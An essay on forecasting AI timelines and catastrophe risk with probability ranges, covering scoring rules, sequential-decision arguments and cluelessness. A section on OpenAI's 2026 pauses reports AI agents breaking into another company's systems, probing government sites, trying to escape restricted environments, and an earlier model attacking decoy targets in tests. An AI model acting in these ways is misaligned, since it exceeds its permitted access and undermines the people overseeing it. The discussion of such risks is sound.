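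His test has its own problem. Few people could give a reason for preferring a median of 2030 to one of 2031, or 2031 to 2032, and so on. A forecaster who keeps both dates in every such pair will end up keeping 2060 and every year after it. The test therefore has to compare dates that are far apart, which leaves the ends of the range vague. This doesn't justify going back to a single date, since the forecaster can't say why it should be 2030 rather than 2031.

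### What a range can rule out

DiGiovanni rejects 2060 as a median date for human-level AI. He trusts his sense that progress is too fast for that because he thinks that sense reflects what he has learned from research and cautious projections. A newcomer to the field who merely felt that 2060 was too late would not be entitled to rule it out.

A forecaster who gives a range can still decide some bets that a totally ignorant one could not. Suppose every function in a forecaster's representor has a median between 40 and 50 months. The forecaster should accept an even bet that the milestone will come within 60 months and refuse one that it will come within 30, because every function gives the first a probability above 50% and the second a probability below 50%. The functions disagree about which side of an even bet is better only for deadlines between 40 and 50 months.

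The commenter who raised the first objection also said that a range of probabilities is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number. This is true, and it means that a reader who wants the forecaster's median can't have one. DiGiovanni worried that people would take him to mean that nothing can be called more likely than anything else.

Published medians can also change substantially within months. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A sharp credence should move when evidence arrives, so this change doesn't show that he should have given a range. But a reader planning around late 2029 would have benefited from knowing how likely that estimate was to change.

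DiGiovanni's larger reason for caring about this question is an argument about unawareness and altruism, which he restates in *Cluelessness* (2026) and which Grilo hoped to escape by requiring sharp credences. For AI, the important ranges would be those that include a break-even point. Suppose a pause in AI development would do as much good if it worked as harm if it failed, so that the break-even point is 50%. If someone's credence that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe runs from 45% to 65%, the non-dominated-set rule permits them either to support it or to oppose it. A range for the median date of a coding milestone may be much narrower than that, so accepting DiGiovanni's advice about dates doesn't commit anyone to his conclusion about altruism.

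### Probabilities that nobody can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further than DiGiovanni. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them good reasons, and that no existing estimate has good enough reasons behind it.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does. Choosing which cases count as similar always takes some judgment, and for car accidents that choice might change the answer by 20%. For human extinction, people have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons. Neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

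A forecaster can also use a theory to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No theory connects computing power to losing control of AI in this way.

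The third is to point to a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction, and add that a good record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score, or a trillion with another common scoring method.

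These figures are so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either method. Only about 1,000 of these would concern such rare events. That is still far more than anyone could collect about disasters, but the error is detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

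Their premises support giving a range more than giving no estimate. They say that no forecaster has a precise estimate of something so uncertain. Even if the evidence doesn't favor 1% over 3%, it need not be equally compatible with 90%, and they clearly don't think it is. They believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgment about probabilities even without a number. A government that declines to use any estimate still has to choose a policy, and that policy will suit some levels of risk better than others.

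One recommendation is to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. This matters because many precautions have drawbacks and no benefit except reducing the risk. Such a precaution does more harm than good if the risk is negligible, so the recommendation rules it out, just as a sharp credence of zero would. Someone who took the whole range seriously could not reject it so easily.

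Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the asymmetry is political, since only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. This is a reasonable view of how governments should act when the evidence is poor, and it may be right. But it is a rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities, an alternative to gamma-maximin and the permissive rules, and it doesn't show that forecasters have nothing to report.

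A second reader raised a problem that applies to both single numbers and ranges. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of being destroyed by one would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking for asteroids. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and it can't learn that from a forecast that already includes everyone's likely precautions.

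### Hickman's case for giving numbers anyway

Molly Hickman replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She thinks that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer. When 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to common phrases of this kind, their answers differed widely.

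She also thinks numbers help people find out why they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would be more worried if a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks it has an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

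The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the present risk, which is ten times their whole estimate. If the attack has a 1% chance, their estimate after it can be at most one in 10,000. This error supports Hickman, because nobody could have found it if the example had used only words like "remote" and "much more worried".

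Hickman's argument against vague words supports ranges just as well as single numbers. Someone who put the present risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 could make the same check. DiGiovanni isn't recommending vague words.

Her best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. On December 11, 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Before then, *Foreign Policy* had said an invasion was unlikely, and Al Jazeera had published an article saying it would not happen. A reader who followed the forecast as it changed would have been much better prepared.

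This is a good case for forecasting invasions, but a single success can't show that 34% was better than 25% or 45%. The question was also about a war that newspapers were already discussing, and people could follow the troops' movements. Hickman thinks AI risk is similar because we can revise our forecasts as events occur and stop trusting people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they too would use forecasts of AI milestones from people with good records. They disagree with Hickman about whether someone who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do has shown any skill at predicting whether it will kill everyone. It seems fair to give such a person some extra credit, but it is hard to say how much.

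### What forecasters lose by rounding

Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on how two forecasts with the same probability can deserve different responses, depending, for instance, on how good the evidence is. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Zeckhauser and others tested whether exact numbers are worth having. They replaced each of 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics with the value for a broader category and measured how much accuracy was lost. Some of the categories matched phrases that American intelligence analysts use, such as "unlikely" and "very likely".

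Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the superforecasters lost the most accuracy. The result did not depend on very high or low probabilities, or on questions whose deadlines were short by the tournament's standards. So at least some of the detail that many people would have dismissed as false precision was informative.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the Brier score, a penalty that is smaller for better forecasts. A forecaster who says q is penalized (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

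p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is unavoidable, and (q − p)² is the cost of saying something other than p.

The formula suggests why rounding hurts good forecasters more. They can tell that many events are very unlikely, so their penalties are small to begin with, and the same rounding raises them by a larger percentage. A forecaster who always knows the true probability, and whose questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, has an average penalty of 0.167. Sorting their forecasts into seven equal categories and replacing each with the middle of its category raises that penalty by 0.0017, or about 1%. But on a question where they correctly say 2%, the unavoidable penalty is only 0.0196, and rounding to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest category, adds 0.0026, or 13%.

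The study is evidence that being unable to explain a forecast's last digit is not enough reason to use a range for tournament questions. A forecaster may be right to choose 40% over 50% without being able to say why. DiGiovanni needs to claim that AI forecasters can't choose well between such numbers, not just that they can't explain their choices.

That claim is plausible for extinction. Many of the tournament's questions had answers within months, so participants could learn from their mistakes and the organizers could see who was good. No one will ever score a correct forecast of human extinction. Even for less extreme questions, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* warns that superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term political events and may not be as good at long-range forecasts of a new technology. The commenter adds that in 2022 they made very inaccurate forecasts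 about computing power.

Nobody has measured whether the difference between 2% and 8% in a forecast of extinction contains any information, so we can't conclude that rounding would be harmless. DiGiovanni's position fits this situation fairly well, since he would let the width of a range depend on how much the question differs from those people have shown skill at forecasting.

### Scoring an honest range

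Tournaments can reward honest numbers because the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they really believe. The Brier score has this property because (q − p)² in the formula above is zero only when q equals p. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus also uses, is strictly proper too.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for honestly reporting a single probability, but it is hard to design a rule that does the same for ranges. Suppose a forecaster's credence in some event runs from 2% to 8%. If we average the Brier penalties for the two ends, the range gets a penalty of 0.9034 if the event happens and 0.0034 if it doesn't. Reporting 5% gets 0.9025 or 0.0025, which is lower by 0.0009 in either case, so the forecaster has a reason to hide their range. If we instead count only the penalty for whichever end turns out to be closer,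 the best report is always 0 to 100%, because its penalty is always zero.

If single numbers are scored with the Brier score, no formula for scoring ranges can both give forecasters a reason to report a range and discourage those with sharp credences from pretending to have one. Plotted against the true probability p, the expected penalty for any report is a straight line, and the lines for single numbers all touch the curve p(1 − p) from above. If the line for a range dips below the curve at some probability, a forecaster with that sharp credence will expect a lower penalty from reporting the range. If it never does, some single number scores at least as well as the range whether or not the event occurs.

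Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012) that no strictly proper score for ranges exists if each score has to be a single real number. They did find one for gamma-maximin forecasters that uses scores with more than one part. The later parts count only when the earlier ones are tied, as in alphabetical order. This solves the mathematical problem, but such a score is hard to turn into prize money.

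Under the ordinary Brier score, the number a forecaster with a range from 2% to 8% should report depends on their decision rule. A forecaster who uses gamma-maximin reports 8%, because the expected penalty for any low report is worst at the top of the range. One who uses the non-dominated-set rule may report any number from 2% to 8%. Either way, a reader can't tell the forecaster apart from someone with a sharp credence.

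Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters with a range of estimates should report the high end, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. In a footnote, they say that these forecasters have an incentive to report the average. Both statements can be true, but of different forecasters. Those who have a probability distribution over the estimates do best under the logarithmic score by reporting that distribution's average, even with the severe penalty for 0%. If the whole range is below 50%, only those who refuse to weight the estimates and guard against the worst of them should report the top.

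Betting prices can reveal a forecaster's range of probabilities if the forecaster chooses one step at a time, but not if they treat the whole procedure as a single plan. Suppose we ask for the highest price they would pay for a ticket worth 100 if the event happens, and the lowest price at which they would sell one. We then pick a price at random and toss a coin to decide whether they are the buyer or the seller. A gamma-maximin forecaster who already knows their role will want to buy only below 2 and sell only above 8, which reveals the whole range. But if they have to name both prices before the coin toss, they will give 8 for both, which hides the range. This happens because buying and selling partly hedge each other, as Elga's two bets do.

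More recent proposals do not seek a score that works for every purpose. Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024), judge ranges relative to a particular decision problem. They also find that a good score and good calibration need not coincide for ranges, as they do for single numbers. If calibration means, for example, that between 2% and 8% of the events given a range of 2% to 8% happen, then a forecaster who always said 0 to 100% would be perfectly calibrated but provide no useful information.

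*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), by Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet, proposes that the recipient announce in advance how they will turn a forecaster's range of probabilities into a decision. They might use its average or its worst case. The forecaster can then use the same method to settle their own indecision about what to report. A single announced method isn't enough, because a forecaster who knows that only the average counts can report 4–6% instead of 2–8% without penalty. The recipient therefore chooses at random among several methods, which makes the honest range the forecaster's best answer.

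These schemes still need an outcome to score forecasts against. Reciprocal scoring, one substitute, rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could stay close to the medians already published. Lohn's three numbers for evidence and ignorance can't be checked against an outcome either. Readers therefore have to judge an extinction forecast, whether it is a range or a single number, by the reasons given for it.

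### Why "under 10%" is worse than either

Forecasters who want to avoid false precision sometimes say only that a risk is "under 10%". A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a probability of 2% could truthfully say this, and so could one who believes 8% or one who has an imprecise credence from 2% to 8%. Suppose an official is deciding whether to buy a safeguard that would remove a risk of losing 100.

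| What the forecaster reports | Expected gain if the safeguard costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | −3 | −7 |
| 8% | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| 2% to 8% | 1 to 7 | −3 to 3 | −7 to −1 |
| Under 10% | −1 to 9 | −5 to 5 | −9 to 1 |

Given a range from 2% to 8%, the official should buy at 1 and refuse at 9, but the decision at 5 remains open. "Under 10%" is too vague to settle any of the three decisions, because the probability could be anywhere from 0% to just below 10%. The two sharp forecasters give opposite advice at a price of 5, and an official told only "under 10%" wouldn't learn that they disagree.

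Reporting only "under 10%" would also conceal which of the two forecasters was better. Suppose one always said 2% and the other always said 8% on a long series of independent questions where the true probability was always 8%. After a little over 200 questions, the Brier score would be 95% likely to favor the one who said 8%. If both had said "under 10%" each time, no number of questions would be enough to show which was better.

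A forecaster who thinks 2% is better supported than 8% should say 2%, even if they can't fully explain why. A forecaster who doesn't think either is better supported should give the range from 2% to 8% and say what rules out 1% and 20%. If a tournament accepts only single numbers, the second forecaster has to pick one, but can still say in the written explanation that it stands for a range. Readers will often quote the number without the explanation, which is a risk for every forecast with caveats.

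## A staged decision about a dangerous AI system

When a forecaster reports a range of probabilities, someone else must decide how to act on it, often in several steps. OpenAI faced such a decision in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the first steps. The company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it trained and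 tested on a smaller scale to see how its models behaved.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

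In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It resumed on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Anthropic then delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

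Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives a probability of harm, either as a single number or as a range. Their percentages are mostly test results. For example, an earlier model tried to attack decoy targets in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in ten. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any large reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be full arguments about risk, like those in aviation or nuclear power, though the company admits it can't yet make them as rigorous. Such an argument could easily include a range of probabilities.

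### Safeguards and deployment

OpenAI published no probabilities, so the following model uses invented payoffs. Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and suppose for now that the company's actions cannot change the probability of H. The company's credence in H spans 0.1% to 25%, the medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

The company first decides whether to build safeguards, and then whether to deploy its system. Compared with doing neither, building safeguards gains 90 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise, while deploying loses 80 if H is true and gains 15 otherwise. If the company does both, its payoff is the sum of the two.

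| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain | Over the range | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | 90 | −10 | 100p − 10 | −9.9 to 15 | above 15.8% |
| Deployment only | −80 | 15 | 15 − 95p | −8.75 to 14.9 | below 10% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 5 + 5p | 5 to 6.25 | between 10% and 15.8% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Under the non-dominated-set rule, safeguards and deployment are each optional when considered separately. But doing both gains 10 if H is true and 5 if it is false, so a company that refuses both is worse off either way. Elga's two bets have the same structure.

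A company could do this if its finance department refused to pay for safeguards because the risk may be only 0.1%, and its safety department refused to approve deployment because the risk may be 25%. Each department has a reasonable case, but no single estimate supports both, because refusing safeguards makes sense only if the risk is below 10% and refusing deployment makes sense only if it is above 15.8%.

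Making the second choice fit the first isn't always an improvement. Under Plan or Sequence, a company that has refused safeguards must then deploy without them, which has an expected loss of 8.75 if the risk is 25%. Few people would think that a company should release a dangerous system because it has already turned down protection. If refusing both safeguards and deployment is a mistake, it seems better to place the mistake at the first step. Sud's rule does this by requiring the company to accept whichever option comes first. But if the deployment decision came first, the rule would require the company to deploy before deciding whether to build safeguards.

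The gamma-maximin choice depends on what the company already stands to lose. If the payoffs in the table are its only stake in H, a gamma-maximin company that looks ahead will build safeguards and deploy, just as Sally takes both bets. But unlike Sally, who had no stake in the rain apart from her bets, everyone already stands to lose from an AI catastrophe. Suppose the company would lose 100 if H were true and it did nothing. Safeguards alone would then fully insure it, leaving it at −10 whether or not H is true. The lowest expected total is −10 for safeguards alone, −18.75 for both, −25 for neither and −33.75 for deployment alone. The company therefore builds safeguards and doesn't deploy.

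The existing loss makes no difference to the two permissive rules, because it lowers every plan's expected value by the same amount under any given function. So how exposed we already are can affect the choice only under the cautious rule.

### Drifting to a worse option

A permissive rule can also lead someone from one option to a slightly worse version of it. Suppose that the company can afford safeguards or deployment but not both, and that it has ordered safeguards at a discount worth 1. The order has an expected gain of 100p − 9. The company may cancel it and switch to deployment, because deployment is better if the risk is below 12.3%. After the discount expires, the company may switch back to safeguards at full price, because safeguards are better than deployment if the risk is above 12.8%. It then has the same safeguards it first ordered, but its expected gain is lower by 1 under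 every probability in its range.

As with refusing both bets, no single probability supports both switches. Philosophers call a series like this a money pump, because the loss can grow without limit if every return to safeguards adds another 1 to it. Sud's example of adding a bonus to one of two bets works similarly. The non-dominated-set rule permits each switch when the company considers it separately, but it would forbid the series if the company could choose the whole series in advance, since keeping the order is better under every function.

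Gamma-maximin and the midpoint rule prevent the drift because they rank every pair of options. A company that uses either rule will switch only to an option that ranks at least as high as its current one, so it can't end up with one that ranks lower than the option it started with.

One proposed remedy keeps the permissive rule but adds the condition that an agent may never take an option that is worse, under every function, than one it has already turned down. The company may still cancel its order and deploy, but it may not then go back to safeguards at the full price, because it has turned down the same safeguards for 1 less.

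Elga would probably object, as in the Sally argument, that this makes the past matter when it shouldn't. Suppose another company is planning to deploy and has the same beliefs, options and payoffs as the first, but was never offered the discount. Under the remedy, the second company is allowed to switch to safeguards and the first is not.

The remedy also has a more practical problem. Suppose that after switching to deployment, the company learns that the risk is at least 20%. Safeguards now have an expected gain of 10 to 15, and deployment has an expected loss of 4 to 8.75. Every function favors safeguards, but the remedy forbids them because the company once turned down a cheaper version, which would be a terrible reason to go ahead with a dangerous deployment. Someone with a sharp credence can also give up a good option by mistake, and they should still take the next best one.

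The remedy therefore needs an exception for cases where the remaining options can now be ranked. With this exception, it decides only between options that the permissive rule allows, so a company could adopt it as a policy without ever doing anything the rule forbids. Elga's objection then has less force, because both companies are subject to the same rational requirements and one just happens to have a useful habit. But a defender who says this has to admit that a company without the habit can end up with a worse option while being rational at every step.

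### Which of Elga's conditions hold

Elga's argument is about what a perfectly rational agent would do in one carefully described case. It isn't refuted if real decisions about AI don't fit that description, because someone could still offer the company a pair of ordinary bets on H. But it may then give AI developers no reason to avoid ranges.

Elga's examples involve money and the AI case involves a catastrophe, but this difference matters little. Elga assumes that his agent values each dollar equally only for convenience, and he says that his examples could be adapted to other ways of valuing outcomes. The other differences between his examples and the AI case are more serious.

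Elga's agent cannot influence whether H is true, but AI developers usually hope they can. OpenAI describes alignment as reducing the likelihood of harmful actions, and security measures as limiting what AI systems can affect. The model above allows only for the second kind of protection. Suppose instead that a catastrophe costs 200 and has probability p if the company does nothing. Safeguards cost 10 and halve that probability, while deployment earns 15 and doubles it. The expected gain is then 100p − 10 from safeguards alone, as before, and 15 − 200p from deployment alone. If the company does both, the probability of catastrophe remains p, and the expected gain is 5 under every probability function.

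But the company no longer has a sure gain. If it does both, a catastrophe might happen that would not have happened if it had done neither. This weakens Elga's argument, because his premise was about refusing something certain to be better. A defender of ranges could forbid only sure losses, as in Bradley's version of the urn with two draws, and say that the company may refuse both. The permissive rules would still forbid refusing both if the company chose the whole plan at once.

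Even that depends on knowing exactly how well the safeguards work. Suppose they might reduce the risk by as little as 10%. If p is 25%, deployment doubles it to 50% and the safeguards reduce it only to 45%. Doing both is then 35 worse than doing neither, so refusing both is permissible even as a single plan. Developers are probably at least this unsure about their safeguards, so many real pairs of decisions may contain no clear mistake for a permissive rule to allow.

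Developers also don't know which choices they will have later. OpenAI gave no date for restarting the largest run when it described its August pause, and it could hardly have planned for a second pause in September. Its rivals' plans also matter. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covers an essay in which OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

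In the first model, suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that it will later be able to deploy. If the risk is 0.1%, the plan to build safeguards and deploy if possible has an expected gain of −9.9 + 0.5 × 14.9 = −2.45. Refusing safeguards and then deployment is therefore no longer worse under every function, and would be only if the chance of being able to deploy were above about 66%. This uncertainty weakens Elga's argument considerably for decisions that are years apart, though less for those a company has already scheduled. It is also a problem for gamma-maximin, which led to both options only because the company could count on the second.

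Elga also stipulates that the agent's opinion about H stays the same throughout, whereas OpenAI's opinion was meant to change and did. On August 7 OpenAI thought that Astra might have critical abilities, and by September 1, after gathering more evidence, it thought that Astra had them.

Even someone with a sharp credence can reasonably refuse both options when their beliefs change between steps. Suppose a company is exactly 5% confident of H and must decide about safeguards before it runs a test. Safeguards have an expected loss of 5, so it refuses them. The test has a one in five chance of raising its credence to 20%, and will otherwise lower it to 1.25%. If its credence rises to 20%, deployment has an expected loss of 4, so the company refuses that too and ends up with neither, although having both would have been better whether or not H is true. An outsider who sees a developer turn down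 safeguards and later deployment therefore can't conclude that it has imprecise credences or that it has made a mistake.

This difference also weakens Elga's argument, but it creates another difficulty for using ranges, because a gamma-maximin agent may abandon their plan when evidence arrives, or even accept a loss to avoid the evidence. OpenAI instead accepted delays to gather evidence by testing smaller runs first.

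The last difference is that some steps can't be undone. The company can lift a pause, but it can't reverse an attack already carried out with its model. Elga's bets are also final, so irreversibility doesn't weaken his argument when both options lapse after the company refuses them. But if the company can return to a refused option later, refusing both may just be waiting. Irreversibility also blocks some kinds of drift, because a company can go from deployment back to safeguards while both are only plans, but not after the damage has happened.

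The new difficulty is that permissive rules let the company skip a test to avoid even a small loss from delay. Suppose the company can deploy now or wait for a perfect test and deploy only if H is false. The expected gain is 15 − 95p from deploying now and 15(1 − p) from waiting, so waiting is better by 80p. If delay doesn't reduce the gain, every function favors waiting. But if the risk is 0.1%, waiting is better by only 0.08. So if delay reduces the gain by even 0.1, the company may skip the test, despite thinking that the risk could be as high as 25%. A company using the midpoint rule would wait even if delay reduced the gain by up to about 10.

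Delays have serious downsides in practice. OpenAI says that stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI said in November that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". If OpenAI had put the probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 25% and followed a permissive rule, the rule might have allowed it either to pause or not.

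### When precaution is merely optional

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds a similar result for altruistic spending in general. He starts from the premise that the indirect effects of our actions matter enormously and are almost impossible to predict. For example, about 5,000 dollars given to the Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life, while Make-A-Wish spends about 7,500 dollars to grant one sick child's wish. Saving lives also affects population, economic growth and much else for centuries, and the total of these effects could be good or bad. If the range for these effects is wide enough to outweigh the direct benefit, the non-dominated-set rule permits giving to either charity, even though saving a life seems obviously better.

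The same reasoning applies to spending on catastrophic risk, even when we know the risk. Suppose everyone agreed that H had a probability of exactly 25%, so that safeguards had an expected gain of 15. The safeguards might also delay medical research, let a less careful company take the lead, or set a good example that others follow. If these further effects could be worth anything from −20 to 20, the expected gain from safeguards would range from −5 to 35. Building them would still be optional, and more research on H alone would not change that.

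The rule permits spending on safeguards just as much as it permits refusing. But people who work on catastrophic risk usually think that their cause deserves priority, not just that spending on it is permissible. Mogensen concludes that if we take the long-term future seriously and admit how uncertain we are, no compelling decision theory supports the priorities that effective altruists usually defend.

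One reply is that we should just do our best to estimate everything. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, a 2023 essay, calls this answer "run the numbers" and describes how philosophers have responded to it. Hilary Greaves, who introduced the problem of complex cluelessness, allows that it may be right in the end but thinks something deeper is going on. Mogensen calls it naive because he doesn't think such profound uncertainty can be reduced to an exact value or distribution. The essay's title refers to another possibility, that our credences are sharp but fragile, meaning further thought or evidence could easily change them.

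Settling on a single probability does at least produce a decision. A company that puts the risk at 12% should build the safeguards in the first model, for an expected gain of 2, and one that puts it at 8% should not, because building them would have an expected loss of 2. But if neither company can say why it chose its number over the other's, their choices look arbitrary, which is the problem that made people want ranges.

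Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that Mogensen understates how deep our uncertainty is. If so, narrowing a few of the ranges is unlikely to restore the usual priorities.

Another reply is to look for information in the representor beyond whether its members all agree. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* takes this approach. A commenter on that post likes the idea but doubts that it can work as proposed. The commenter says that any plausible rule would have to use such information if the representor contained it and it were meaningful, but whether the representor does contain it is an open question.

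The safeguards show why one might doubt it. They have a positive expected gain when the risk is above 10%, which covers about 60% of the range from 0.1% to 25%. If we measure the range by ratios instead, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%, the same values cover only about 17% of it. To treat the 60% as a reason for building the safeguards, we would need a reason to prefer the first scale, and that is very close to needing a probability distribution over the range.

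Mogensen has also examined an alternative, robust satisficing, with the philosopher David Thorstad. Someone who follows this norm looks for an option that does acceptably well in as many plausible scenarios as possible, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, developed methods for applying it to long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether its appeal implicitly depends on the probabilities it is supposed to do without, and why we should settle for an acceptable option when we could look for the best one.

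Robust satisficing can require safeguards, but whether it does depends on how large a loss counts as acceptable. Suppose again that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 if the company did nothing, and leave deployment aside. Safeguards then mean a loss of 10 whatever happens, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 to 25. If an expected loss of up to 12 is acceptable, safeguards meet the standard across the whole range, while doing nothing fails when the risk is above 12%, so the company should build safeguards. If only a loss of up to 5 is acceptable, safeguards never meet the standard, while doing nothing meets it whenever the risk is 5% or less. A company that tolerates smaller losses would therefore leave itself unprotected, and the range doesn't determine which standard it should use.
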